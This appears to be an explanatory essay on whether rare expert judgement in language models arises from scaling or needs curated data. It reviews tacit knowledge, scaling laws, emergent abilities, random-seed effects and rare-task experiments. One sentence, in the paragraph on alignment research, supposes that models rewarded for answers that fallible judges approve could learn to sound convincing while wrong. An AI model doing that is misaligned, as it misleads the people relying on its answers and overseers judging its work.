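# Whether rare expert reasoning emerges from scaling or needs curated training data

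## What rare expert reasoning is and how a model could acquire it

A large language model is a program trained to predict a very large body of writing, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. That writing contains much of what human experts know, such as facts, standard methods and finished proofs. But some of what makes a person good at research or philosophy hardly appears in it. For example, an experienced chemist may drop a line of work that looks fine on paper, and a philosopher may go straight to the faulty premise in a tidy argument. Researchers disagree about whether language models acquire this kind of judgement as a by-product of larger training runs (scaling), or whether people have to select, write or commission training data for it (curation).

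### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is know-how that an expert uses but cannot fully put into words. The modern idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, who summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with the example of a cyclist, who can keep their balance without being able to say how, or even while holding a wrong theory of how. He explained this by two kinds of awareness. A person attends to a whole, such as the ride, and relies on many particulars without attending to them. Attending to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

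Polanyi thought science was full of tacit knowledge. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the lists are useless to students who have not practised at the bedside. Taxonomists need years of work before they can classify a new insect. Polanyi suggested that scientists' hunches may rest largely on clues they could not name.

Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to tell all they know, because instructions always leave a gap that the pupil closes by their own effort. If so, a language model may also be able to learn a skill by seeing examples and working out the rest.

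Suppose a biologist two days into a month-long experiment looks at the first plot and stops the run. When a colleague asks why, she can only say that the curve looked wrong. A week later she works out that the control group had drifted in a way that points to a failing incubator. Her decision was good and based on evidence, but she could not explain it until afterwards. Her eventual paper describes the experiment she ran instead, so a model that learns from the paper learns nothing about the abandoned run or her doubt. An expert reasoning trace, meaning a record of the steps an expert went through rather than the finished product, would have had to be made on day two, and even then it would contain only a plot and the words "looked wrong".

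Asking her to write the steps down later raises another problem, which education researchers call the expert blind spot. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, drew on studies in which people think aloud while solving problems. Novices work deliberately, one step at a time, and remember the steps well enough to report them, but many of an expert's steps have become automatic and are harder to remember. Experts also misjudge what learners find hard. When 105 teachers ranked algebra problems by difficulty, the high-school teachers expected bare equations to be easiest and story problems hardest. Students solved fewer than 30% of the equations and more than half of the problems in words. The high-school teachers' ranking had no correlation with the students' results, while middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, predicted the results well. Nathan and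 Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, also found that among 48 trainees, those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to treat equations as a prerequisite for word problems.

School algebra is a long way from research judgement, but experts paid to write out their reasoning may also not remember a step, or not realise that it needs writing down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) points out that most methods for drawing knowledge out of experts depend on the experts' ability to put it into words.

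### Rare, unwritten, hard to check

People who talk about expert skills that models lack tend to run three properties together, and the properties come apart.

A skill is rare in text when only a handful of documents contain it, even if those documents present it very well. Such skills belong to the long tail, the many tasks and facts that each appear very rarely in the training data.

A skill can also be absent from text altogether, either because the people who have it left it out or because it is tacit and they could not write it down. An essay on the science blog Nintil gives an example of each, from its author's work on the design of a large study of ageing in mice. Several papers on one genetically diverse strain had used only female mice without explaining why. When the design team asked, the researchers said they had expected the males to be too aggressive, which they could have stated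 in one line of the paper. The tacit example concerns a gene therapy that combined three genes. Nintil's author asked why those three were chosen and learned that earlier work had linked each of them to health benefits, with seemingly better evidence than for the thousands of alternatives. But according to the essay, the scientists could not have recounted exactly how they got from the literature to those three, even if they had tried.

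The line between private knowledge that experts could state and tacit knowledge blurs in practice, since a newcomer does not know which questions to ask. The importance of unwritten knowledge is also easy to overstate. Nintil reports that most of what the team learned from conversations was private but statable, and that the tacit part refined the study without changing its core.

Finally, the results of a skill can be hard to check. A chess player often cannot explain a strong move, but the game still has a clear result. A researcher may wait a year to learn whether an experiment worked, and one success or failure is weak evidence of whether it was a good choice. Conceptual reasoning is reasoning by argument about questions with no accessible ground truth and no agreed method of settling them. It may never produce a result to check, so benchmarks of it rely on expert ratings.

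| Skill | Rare in text? | Unwritten? | Hard to check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using an obscure proof technique | Yes | No | No |
| Choosing a chess move | No | The moves are recorded, the reasons mostly not | No |
| Judging a philosophical argument | No | Partly | Yes |
| Choosing which experiment to run | Yes | Mostly | Yes, or very slow |

### Can a model trained on words hold tacit knowledge?

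One objection is that a model learning from words cannot, even in principle, acquire knowledge that nobody can put into words. Whether it can depends partly on what "tacit knowledge" means. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies, with neural networks in mind, proposed a less demanding notion of it than Polanyi's. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can satisfy Davies's notion.

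On Davies's account a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule is written nowhere inside it, yet some internal structure produces the behaviour that the rule describes. This is less than explicit knowledge, as when a database stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". It is more than mere conformity, where behaviour happens to fit the rule for whatever reason. Davies set three constraints:

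- The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- One internal mechanism must handle all the cases that a rule covers. A network that answers every question about where the Eiffel Tower stands through one common process passes; a network that has memorised a separate answer for each wording fails.
- Inputs with the same meaning must share some feature that sends them to that common mechanism.

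Davies thought neural networks would fail the last constraint. They represent "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no identical feature for the mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that the features need not be identical. Language models represent similar meanings as nearby vectors, and closeness is enough for them to be processed the same way. As evidence for the common mechanism, Budding cites work in which researchers edited one stored fact so that a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to paraphrases. Budding is cautious about this evidence because the carry-over was incomplete and a later replication found that edits in other parts of the model worked about as well, which weakens the claim that the researchers had located the mechanism.

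Budding's argument removes the objection in principle, because it shows how a network could hold a rule that nobody can read off from it. But it leaves open whether training gives a model enough evidence to form the biologist's rule about suspicious curves. The location of the Eiffel Tower, by contrast, is written down in a great many texts. Davies's notion also differs from Polanyi's, since it concerns how a system stores a rule rather than what a person can say.

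### The stages of training and what each one uses

Training begins with pretraining, which uses far more text than any other stage. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens from web pages, books, code and papers. Developers choose the proportions of the different kinds of text, called the data mixture. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful or right.

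Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a narrower and more carefully selected body of text, such as mathematics, code or worked solutions. Post-training comes next and has two main parts. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good responses written by people or other models. Expert reasoning traces fit most naturally here, though developers can use them in mid-training too.

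Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check produces the score, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or running a program's tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this the major new training stage of 2025 and said that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Where no automatic check exists, developers can use human preferences or a judge model that scores responses, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

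The three properties cause different problems. If a skill is merely rare, developers can find the few documents that show it and give them more weight in training. If nobody wrote the skill down, giving existing text more weight won't help directly, so someone has to record it or let the model discover it. If its results are hard to check, developers can't reward the model automatically, and they lose the easiest way to let it practise.

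### What a falling loss leaves open

Developers can forecast one thing about a training run rather well, which is how accurately the model will predict text. They use a scaling law, a formula that they fit to a series of smaller runs. A common form is

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Lower is better. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. L0 is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, a and b are fitted positive constants. The loss is the sum of the floor, a penalty for the model's limited size, and a penalty for limited data. The size penalty shrinks as a power of N, and the data penalty as a power of D.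 If b were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the data penalty.

L is an average over all tokens, so it can hide what happens to a rare skill. If we sort the tokens by the skill needed to predict them, L is the sum of p_k × L_k over all skills k, where p_k is the share of tokens that depend on skill k and L_k is the average loss on those tokens. If a skill matters for one token in a million and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1, L falls by only 0.000004, which is too little to notice. L can also fall smoothly because the model gets better at more common material, while the rare skill doesn't improve.

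D is also only a count of tokens, so a billion tokens of forum chat and a billion tokens of laboratory notebooks give the same D. However, a different mixture of data would change the formula's fitted constants.

Even if nobody wrote a skill down, I think it would be premature to set p_k to zero, which would mean pretraining could never produce it. Nintil's essay gives the reason for human readers. Someone who reads enough papers in a field builds up a picture that makes new papers predictable, and starts to notice what the papers leave out. A model trained to predict the next line of a methods section might likewise gain from some grasp of why people choose such methods, though how much it gains is an empirical question.

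### Four answers

The classic source for the belief that scale suffices is a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first but then stopped helping, and general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook the handcrafted ones. Sutton singled out two such methods, search and learning. The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think" fails in the end. Applied to research judgement, this would mean training a larger model instead of trying to spell out how a good scientist picks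 an experiment.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he said that clever special methods matter little and listed the few things that do matter: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. He compared reinforcement learning to early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web and began to generalise. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise too as its tasks broaden, but keeps "a little bit" of uncertainty about tasks that nobody can verify, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. If this view is right, rare skills should improve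 with size, data and computation even when nobody trains for them specifically, and removing the few specialist documents should make little difference to a large enough model.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, objects that all this overlooks where the data comes from. Sutton's essay, Rogers observes, warns researchers against building their own knowledge into systems but does not address the knowledge that other people put into the training text. A chess or Go program can generate any number of games, of uniform quality, wherever it needs practice, whereas text has to be written by people, who have their own reasons for writing it. In Rogers's view, model-generated text does not escape this limit, since the generating model depends on the same human sources. Because a few patterns in language are very common and a great many are very rare,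 any large sample covers the common ones and misses many of the rare ones. Developers cannot tell which patterns they have missed, so they patch failures one at a time.

I find the first half of this argument persuasive, and Sutton more or less concedes it. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called language models a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The point about the tail is less secure because it assumes that a model must see a pattern to learn it, whereas a believer in scale expects the model to build rare skills from common ones. The point about generated text is also weaker wherever a computer can check the results, because the check adds information that the generating model did not have.

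Rogers's argument leads to the second answer, that curated data is required. The writer Scott Young argues this for taste in particular, because pretraining is book learning and leaves out whatever judgements experts could not put into words. Young suspects that students pick up taste mainly by watching how a mentor reacts to ideas and experiments, which is the kind of thing ordinary text omits. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies "bake in" skills through mid-training and that a whole supply chain builds them practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. When Patel raised this with Amodei two months later, Amodei declined to speak for other companies, but said that Anthropic builds such environments to make its models generalise, as with pretraining,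 and not to cover every skill. Spending on these environments can therefore fit either view, but performance would distinguish them. If curation is required, performance on a skill should stay flat until relevant examples enter the training mixture, then improve with their number and quality, with little spillover to neighbouring skills.

A third group expects models to acquire the skill through trial and error against a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience. Although people often cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of scaling up language models, he doubts them. He thinks they imitate what people say, lack a real goal, and will probably give way to systems that try things and see what works. On this view, a model could learn the skill even if experts can't put it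 into words, just as a chess program that plays against itself can find strong moves without anyone explaining them.

The method needs a goal with a usable signal and some early success, because if every attempt fails and earns the same score, training has no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Rogers adds that errors made while practicing in the real world harm other people, as when a company lets its customer-service chatbot learn by practicing on customers. If this answer is right, gains should be large where attempts can be checked and smaller where they can't, and the trained model should solve problems that the base model could not solve in any reasonable number of attempts.

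The last possibility is that the base model already has the skill. It is trained on text by experts, students and cranks, and by default it imitates all of them. Perhaps it can reason like the expert but seldom does. Later training would then be elicitation, meaning that it brings out an existing ability. A small set of examples should be enough, further examples should soon stop helping, and larger base models should need fewer examples. The base model should also succeed occasionally if it gets many tries. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct.

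Elicitation and trial and error are easy to confuse because both should raise scores after reinforcement learning. Comparing pass@k at large k before and after training helps distinguish them. If the trained model solves only problems that the base model already solved once in a few hundred tries, training has mostly made a latent ability reliable. This test is imperfect because a base model can guess short answers correctly by luck. The answer may also differ between skills, since scale might well teach a model an obscure proof technique without improving its choice of experiments.

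How models acquire rare expert reasoning matters especially to people who hope to use AI for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some of that work is ordinary engineering with tests that pass or fail, but some is conceptual reasoning, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety holds. Experts have written little of this reasoning down, and its results are hard to check. If scaling is enough, models will become good at this work as they become good at everything else. If curated data is required, somebody has to collect it, and commercial demand gives companies more reason to start with software. If the skill comes only from trial and error, models may get very good at building powerful systems well before they can judge whether those systems are safe, and rewarding them for answers that fallible judges approve could teach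 them to sound convincing even when they are wrong. If the skill is already latent in models, a modest amount of well-chosen data might be enough to bring it out, and a small group could produce that data.

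## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Part of the argument for scale is that language models have suddenly improved at some tasks as they grew. Models of several sizes did no better than guessing, and then a larger one did well. If expert judgement follows this pattern, its absence from one generation of models is weak evidence that the next will lack it too.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of such abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In many cases, the model was given a few solved examples and a new problem in its prompt, with no further training. They measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

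OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test that included adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 operations scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Scores rose well above that only at 3 to 5 × 10^23 operations.

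The third case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and scored above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, about a hundred times the compute at which arithmetic had appeared. A plausible diagnosis of a built-in limit was therefore wrong, which is a reason for caution about claims that next-token prediction can't produce some expert skill.

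Wei and colleagues warned that some abilities "may never emerge", especially on tasks far from anything in the training data. Even the largest models of the time failed dozens of the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection.

### A jump made by the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If the test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and errors are independent, the model's expected score is about p^L. With a ten-token answer:

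| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets make the rise look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would have about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong, and a researcher would then record that it lacked the ability.

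Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether these jumps depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, performance jumped at larger model sizes. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With enough extra test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image classifiers by giving credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row.

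Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models still scoring near chance were already assigning more probability to the right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't ruling out emergent abilities in general.

I think the objection is right about arithmetic, but it matters less in practice than it may seem. People often need the whole result to be correct, since one broken step invalidates a ten-step proof. A model that improves gradually at each step may still become able to write whole proofs abruptly. Someone who measures the steps could predict this. In arithmetic the steps are digits, which are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable list of steps for choosing a good experiment.

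### Jumps that survive smoother scores

A smooth score can also be a poor measure of whether answers are correct. If the correct sum is 4,217 and the model answers 9,217, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 5,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance improved at first and then went flat, and that it correlated poorly with exact answers. Forecasting the smooth score therefore does little to predict how often a model will get the exact answer.

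*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the more serious reply. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against each model's pretraining loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

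Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with scores that change smoothly. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, started falling earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues had found similar gradual progress when they applied the Brier score to LaMDA, another Google model family. But before the threshold, Du's models did no better than a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25%, which scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can approach 0.75 from above just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without learning any law or history.

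A loss threshold fits neatly into the scaling law from the previous section. If an ability appears once the loss drops below some value T, the condition is

A/N^a + B/D^b < T − L0

Developers can reach the loss threshold T with more parameters, more data or both. If T is below the loss floor L0, they can never reach it with that corpus.

Learning the format of the test may explain part of the threshold, but I doubt that it explains all of it. A model that hasn't yet learned to reply with one of four letters will score poorly even if its training covered the material. But one of the eight tests that improved from the start, a reading test called RACE, is also multiple choice and used a similar prompt. GSM8K has no options to choose from and had the same threshold as MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect that the four late tests are harder. However, they used smooth scores only on the two multiple-choice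 exams, so the maths result is still open to Schaeffer's objection.

### The same recipe with different luck

Training depends partly on chance, because a random seed determines the model's initial parameters and often the order of the training data. Most scaling plots show a single run at each size, so readers can't tell whether a larger model did better because of its size or its seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. The two groups also appeared in a smooth measure based on the model's loss on the worst token of each answer.

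This can make a gradual change look like a sudden one. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at the smallest size, then 30%, 60% and 90% at the next three. A lab that trains one model of each size will most likely see the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed, and report that the ability emerges at the third size. Another lab with different seeds might report the second or the fourth. Zhao and colleagues did find a hard minimum, since single-layer models never managed the longer sums however wide they were. But the minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

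To test something closer to a real language model, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, scrambled the final layer, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. The larger model reached that level with a much smaller share of MMLU data. A score near zero means a model isn't producing valid answers, so the experiment mostly tests whether models learn the answer format. It still shows that adding relevant data can change the odds that a training run succeeds in much the same way as adding parameters.

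A curated dataset may not guarantee a skill, though. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a superficial shortcut. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. Even when all of these favoured the correct rule, models trained with some random seeds learned the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sentences may not have been diverse enough.

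These results partly conflict with Du's finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities. In the Qwen experiment, the runs' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU results split into two groups. I suspect loss predicts an ability well on average but poorly for a single run near the threshold, where luck matters most.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears. It compares ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a public family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the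 timing varied by seed.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In a synthetic task where the researchers knew the correct pattern, they nudged the model's attention towards it, and the model learned smoothly and almost immediately instead of going through a long plateau.

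All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, and probably most of the arithmetic ones. It doesn't explain the thresholds and split outcomes that remain under smooth scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, revised October 2026) also argues that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. Nobody knows how much luck matters in the largest models, because training one 80 times would cost too much.

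### Size, data and the kind of task

The curves from 2022 are weaker evidence for scale than they appear, because the models differed in more than size. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, despite using less training compute. Wei and colleagues mention better training data, including more code and multilingual text, and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Similarly, Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion GPT-3 on MMLU, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training tokens and better data filtering.

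Comparisons within one model family better isolate the effect of scale. PaLM's sharp improvement on Word in Context between 62 and 540 billion parameters is a fairly good example, and Du's models provide a better one because they were all trained on the same corpus. I take both as good evidence that scale alone can produce abilities that smaller models lack. Benchmark curves for more recent models are even harder to interpret because developers have also changed the data mixture and added reinforcement learning.

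But these abilities are very different from expert judgement. The web has many sums, exam questions with answers, and discussions of what words mean, so the skills were common in writing even though the exact test items may have been missing from the training text. The closest thing here to evidence on rarity is that Zhao's larger model needed a smaller share of relevant data. That favours scale to some extent, but the model still needed some relevant data, and experiments that plant rare tasks in the training text test the point more directly.

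The tasks also had answer keys. An ability emerges when a model's performance rises above chance, and measuring that requires knowing the right answers and the score that guessing would get. If a model suddenly became good at judging which alignment proposals are promising, there might be no test score that showed it.

Performing above chance is a low standard. A score of 40% on a four-option law exam counts as emergence because guessing would score about 25%, but it is far below what a competent lawyer would score. Wei and colleagues note that an ability can emerge and then level off before it reaches the standard people want. This literature is mostly about when models begin to exceed chance rather than whether they reach the level of an expert.

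### What developers can and cannot forecast

A model "reliably" acquiring a skill could mean that nearly every training run with a given recipe produces the skill, or that developers can predict that it will appear. In the small models that researchers have trained many times, consistency across runs generally improves with size. Predicting that a skill will appear is much harder.

Average loss is the most predictable quantity, but forecasting it still takes care. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings, such as different learning rates, at each size, but saw no law when they tried only four. They also rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but stress that this holds only while the pretraining data stays fixed. This condition is important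 here because curation changes the data.

Scores on particular tasks are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), forecasts of accuracy from compute often work in controlled settings but frequently fail across models with different training pipelines. One reason is that post-training brings out latent abilities to different degrees.

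Forecasts can sometimes improve once a training run is under way. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and continue it the same way. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seed, and they acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler component, which attends to the previous token, always formed first, and its appearance predicted when each model would acquire induction about 975 steps ahead. Prediction intervals 300 steps wide contained the actual step for all 15 held-out models. Training loss predicted the order in which the models would acquire induction equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

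Howe then tried to make the method fail. In a modified artificial language, the same component was useful for another purpose, and it formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction, so the simple alarm was wrong every time. Combining the alarm with an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour fixed the problem. This kind of forecast therefore needs a known ability and a good understanding of the mechanism that comes before it, and nobody has anything like that for research taste.

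The most relevant method for forecasting an ability before anyone trains the larger model is in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Researchers take existing models that are too weak to do a task from a prompt and train them on examples of it. This moves the point of emergence towards weaker models, and more examples move it further. They then fit a curve to these shifts to estimate how strong a future model must be to do the task from a prompt alone. The method worked on GSM8K, and they also applied it to a difficult programming benchmark.

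Training a model on examples of an expert skill and scoring the results could in principle show whether that skill will arrive with scale. But if experts have hardly written the skill down, someone would have to collect expert data to find out whether the next model needs it.

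## Rare tasks planted in pretraining data

The tests behind the emergence curves covered skills that are common in writing, so they reveal little about skills that appear only occasionally in the training text. To study rare skills, researchers need to know how often they occur, but natural skills are hard to count because people express them in so many ways. Researchers can instead invent a task that exists nowhere else and plant examples of it in the text at a chosen rate. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. Larger models learned rarer tasks than smaller models did, and the experiments suggest a reason.

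### Learning skills in order of frequency

The work builds on an older idea, that models first learn the skills they need most often. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assumed that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that the model either has a piece or lacks it. A piece could be a single fact or a method such as addition. They also assumed that training acquires the pieces in order of how often they help to predict text, and that these frequencies follow a power law. If p_k is the share of predictions that need the kth most common piece, then for some positive number s,

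p_k is proportional to 1/k^(1+s)

These assumptions are enough to produce a scaling law. Suppose every piece, once learned, lowers the loss by the same amount g on the predictions that need it. A model with the n most common pieces still lacks all the rarer ones, so its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by

g × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...)

The sum is close to the area under the curve 1/k^(1+s) beyond n, which is proportional to 1/n^s. If each piece uses a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as 1/N^s. This is the size penalty A/N^a from the scaling law, with a = s.

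The data penalty can be derived similarly. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn any piece, ten times as much data lets it learn pieces that are ten times rarer. Because of the power law, the number of pieces learned, n, grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and the excess loss falls as 1/D^(s/(1+s)).

On this theory, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that this can happen. It had 500 subtasks, each of which required a small network to work out whether a particular three of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a fairly definite scale, while the average loss fell smoothly.

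The theory fits real language less well. The losses of six Pythia models followed a power law with s at about 0.083, but a seventh, the largest, didn't fit. On most tokens the loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so a typical prediction probably draws on many pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with a rival "Domino" model, which also has discrete skills but predicts that loss falls at the same rate with more training steps as with more parameters. That prediction seems closer to published scaling laws, though the Domino model doesn't fully match them either.

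If Michaud's theory held exactly with s at 0.083, a skill 1,000 times rarer than another would need 1,000 times as much data and about 590 times as many parameters. These requirements would be large but finite, so scaling could still eventually produce a very rare skill.

### Rare facts

Researchers first measured the effect of rarity on facts, which are easier to search for than skills. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each trivia question, the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not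 simply harder. The researchers also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents, which suggests that the documents caused the difference. They estimated from the trend across model sizes that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions.

The pattern has persisted as models have grown. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 factual questions, in seven grades of obscurity, to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. Even a 1.6-trillion-parameter model could not reliably name the specialty and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) likewise conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail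 Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that scaling has raised average performance but models still fail on rare and specialised knowledge.

But how models learn facts may be a poor guide to how they learn skills. Li found that newer models stored no more obscure facts per parameter than older ones, even though reasoning ability per parameter has risen quickly. A model has to store the year some minor society was founded, since nothing else implies it. But one method can cover any number of cases, and better training can fit it into fewer parameters. Expert judgement needs both facts and methods. The biologist who stopped her experiment used general habits of reading a plot, but she also had to know how failing incubators behave. Kandpal and colleagues found that letting a model look up missing facts reduces its dependence on the training text, but skills are much harder to look up.

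### Which features a small model leaves out

Huang and colleagues start from the scaling law L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is model size and D is the amount of data. Unlimited data removes the last term but not A/N^a, so more data can make up for only some of a smaller model's disadvantage. With the exponents they quote, 0.46 for size and 0.51 for data, a model trained on enough data could match one about four times its size if the larger one had divided a fixed compute budget optimally between size and data. A model much smaller than that would never catch up. The formula doesn't show which part of the data the small model fails to learn.

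To find out, they studied a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Its input is a list of random numbers, and each task requires it to compute certain combinations of them, called features. A feature's strength is the error that results from leaving it out. The input passes through a shared layer of width N, so the network can keep only N features in total. Each task has its own output layer, which uses what the shared layer kept.

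Let f_k be the frequency of task k and λ_kj the strength of its jth feature. The network's average loss is the sum of f_k × λ_kj over all the features it leaves out. Keeping a feature therefore lowers the loss by exactly

u_kj = f_k × λ_kj

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. With room for N features, the network minimises its loss by keeping the N with the highest utility. They also prove that storing blends of features can't do better, provided that the tasks share no features.

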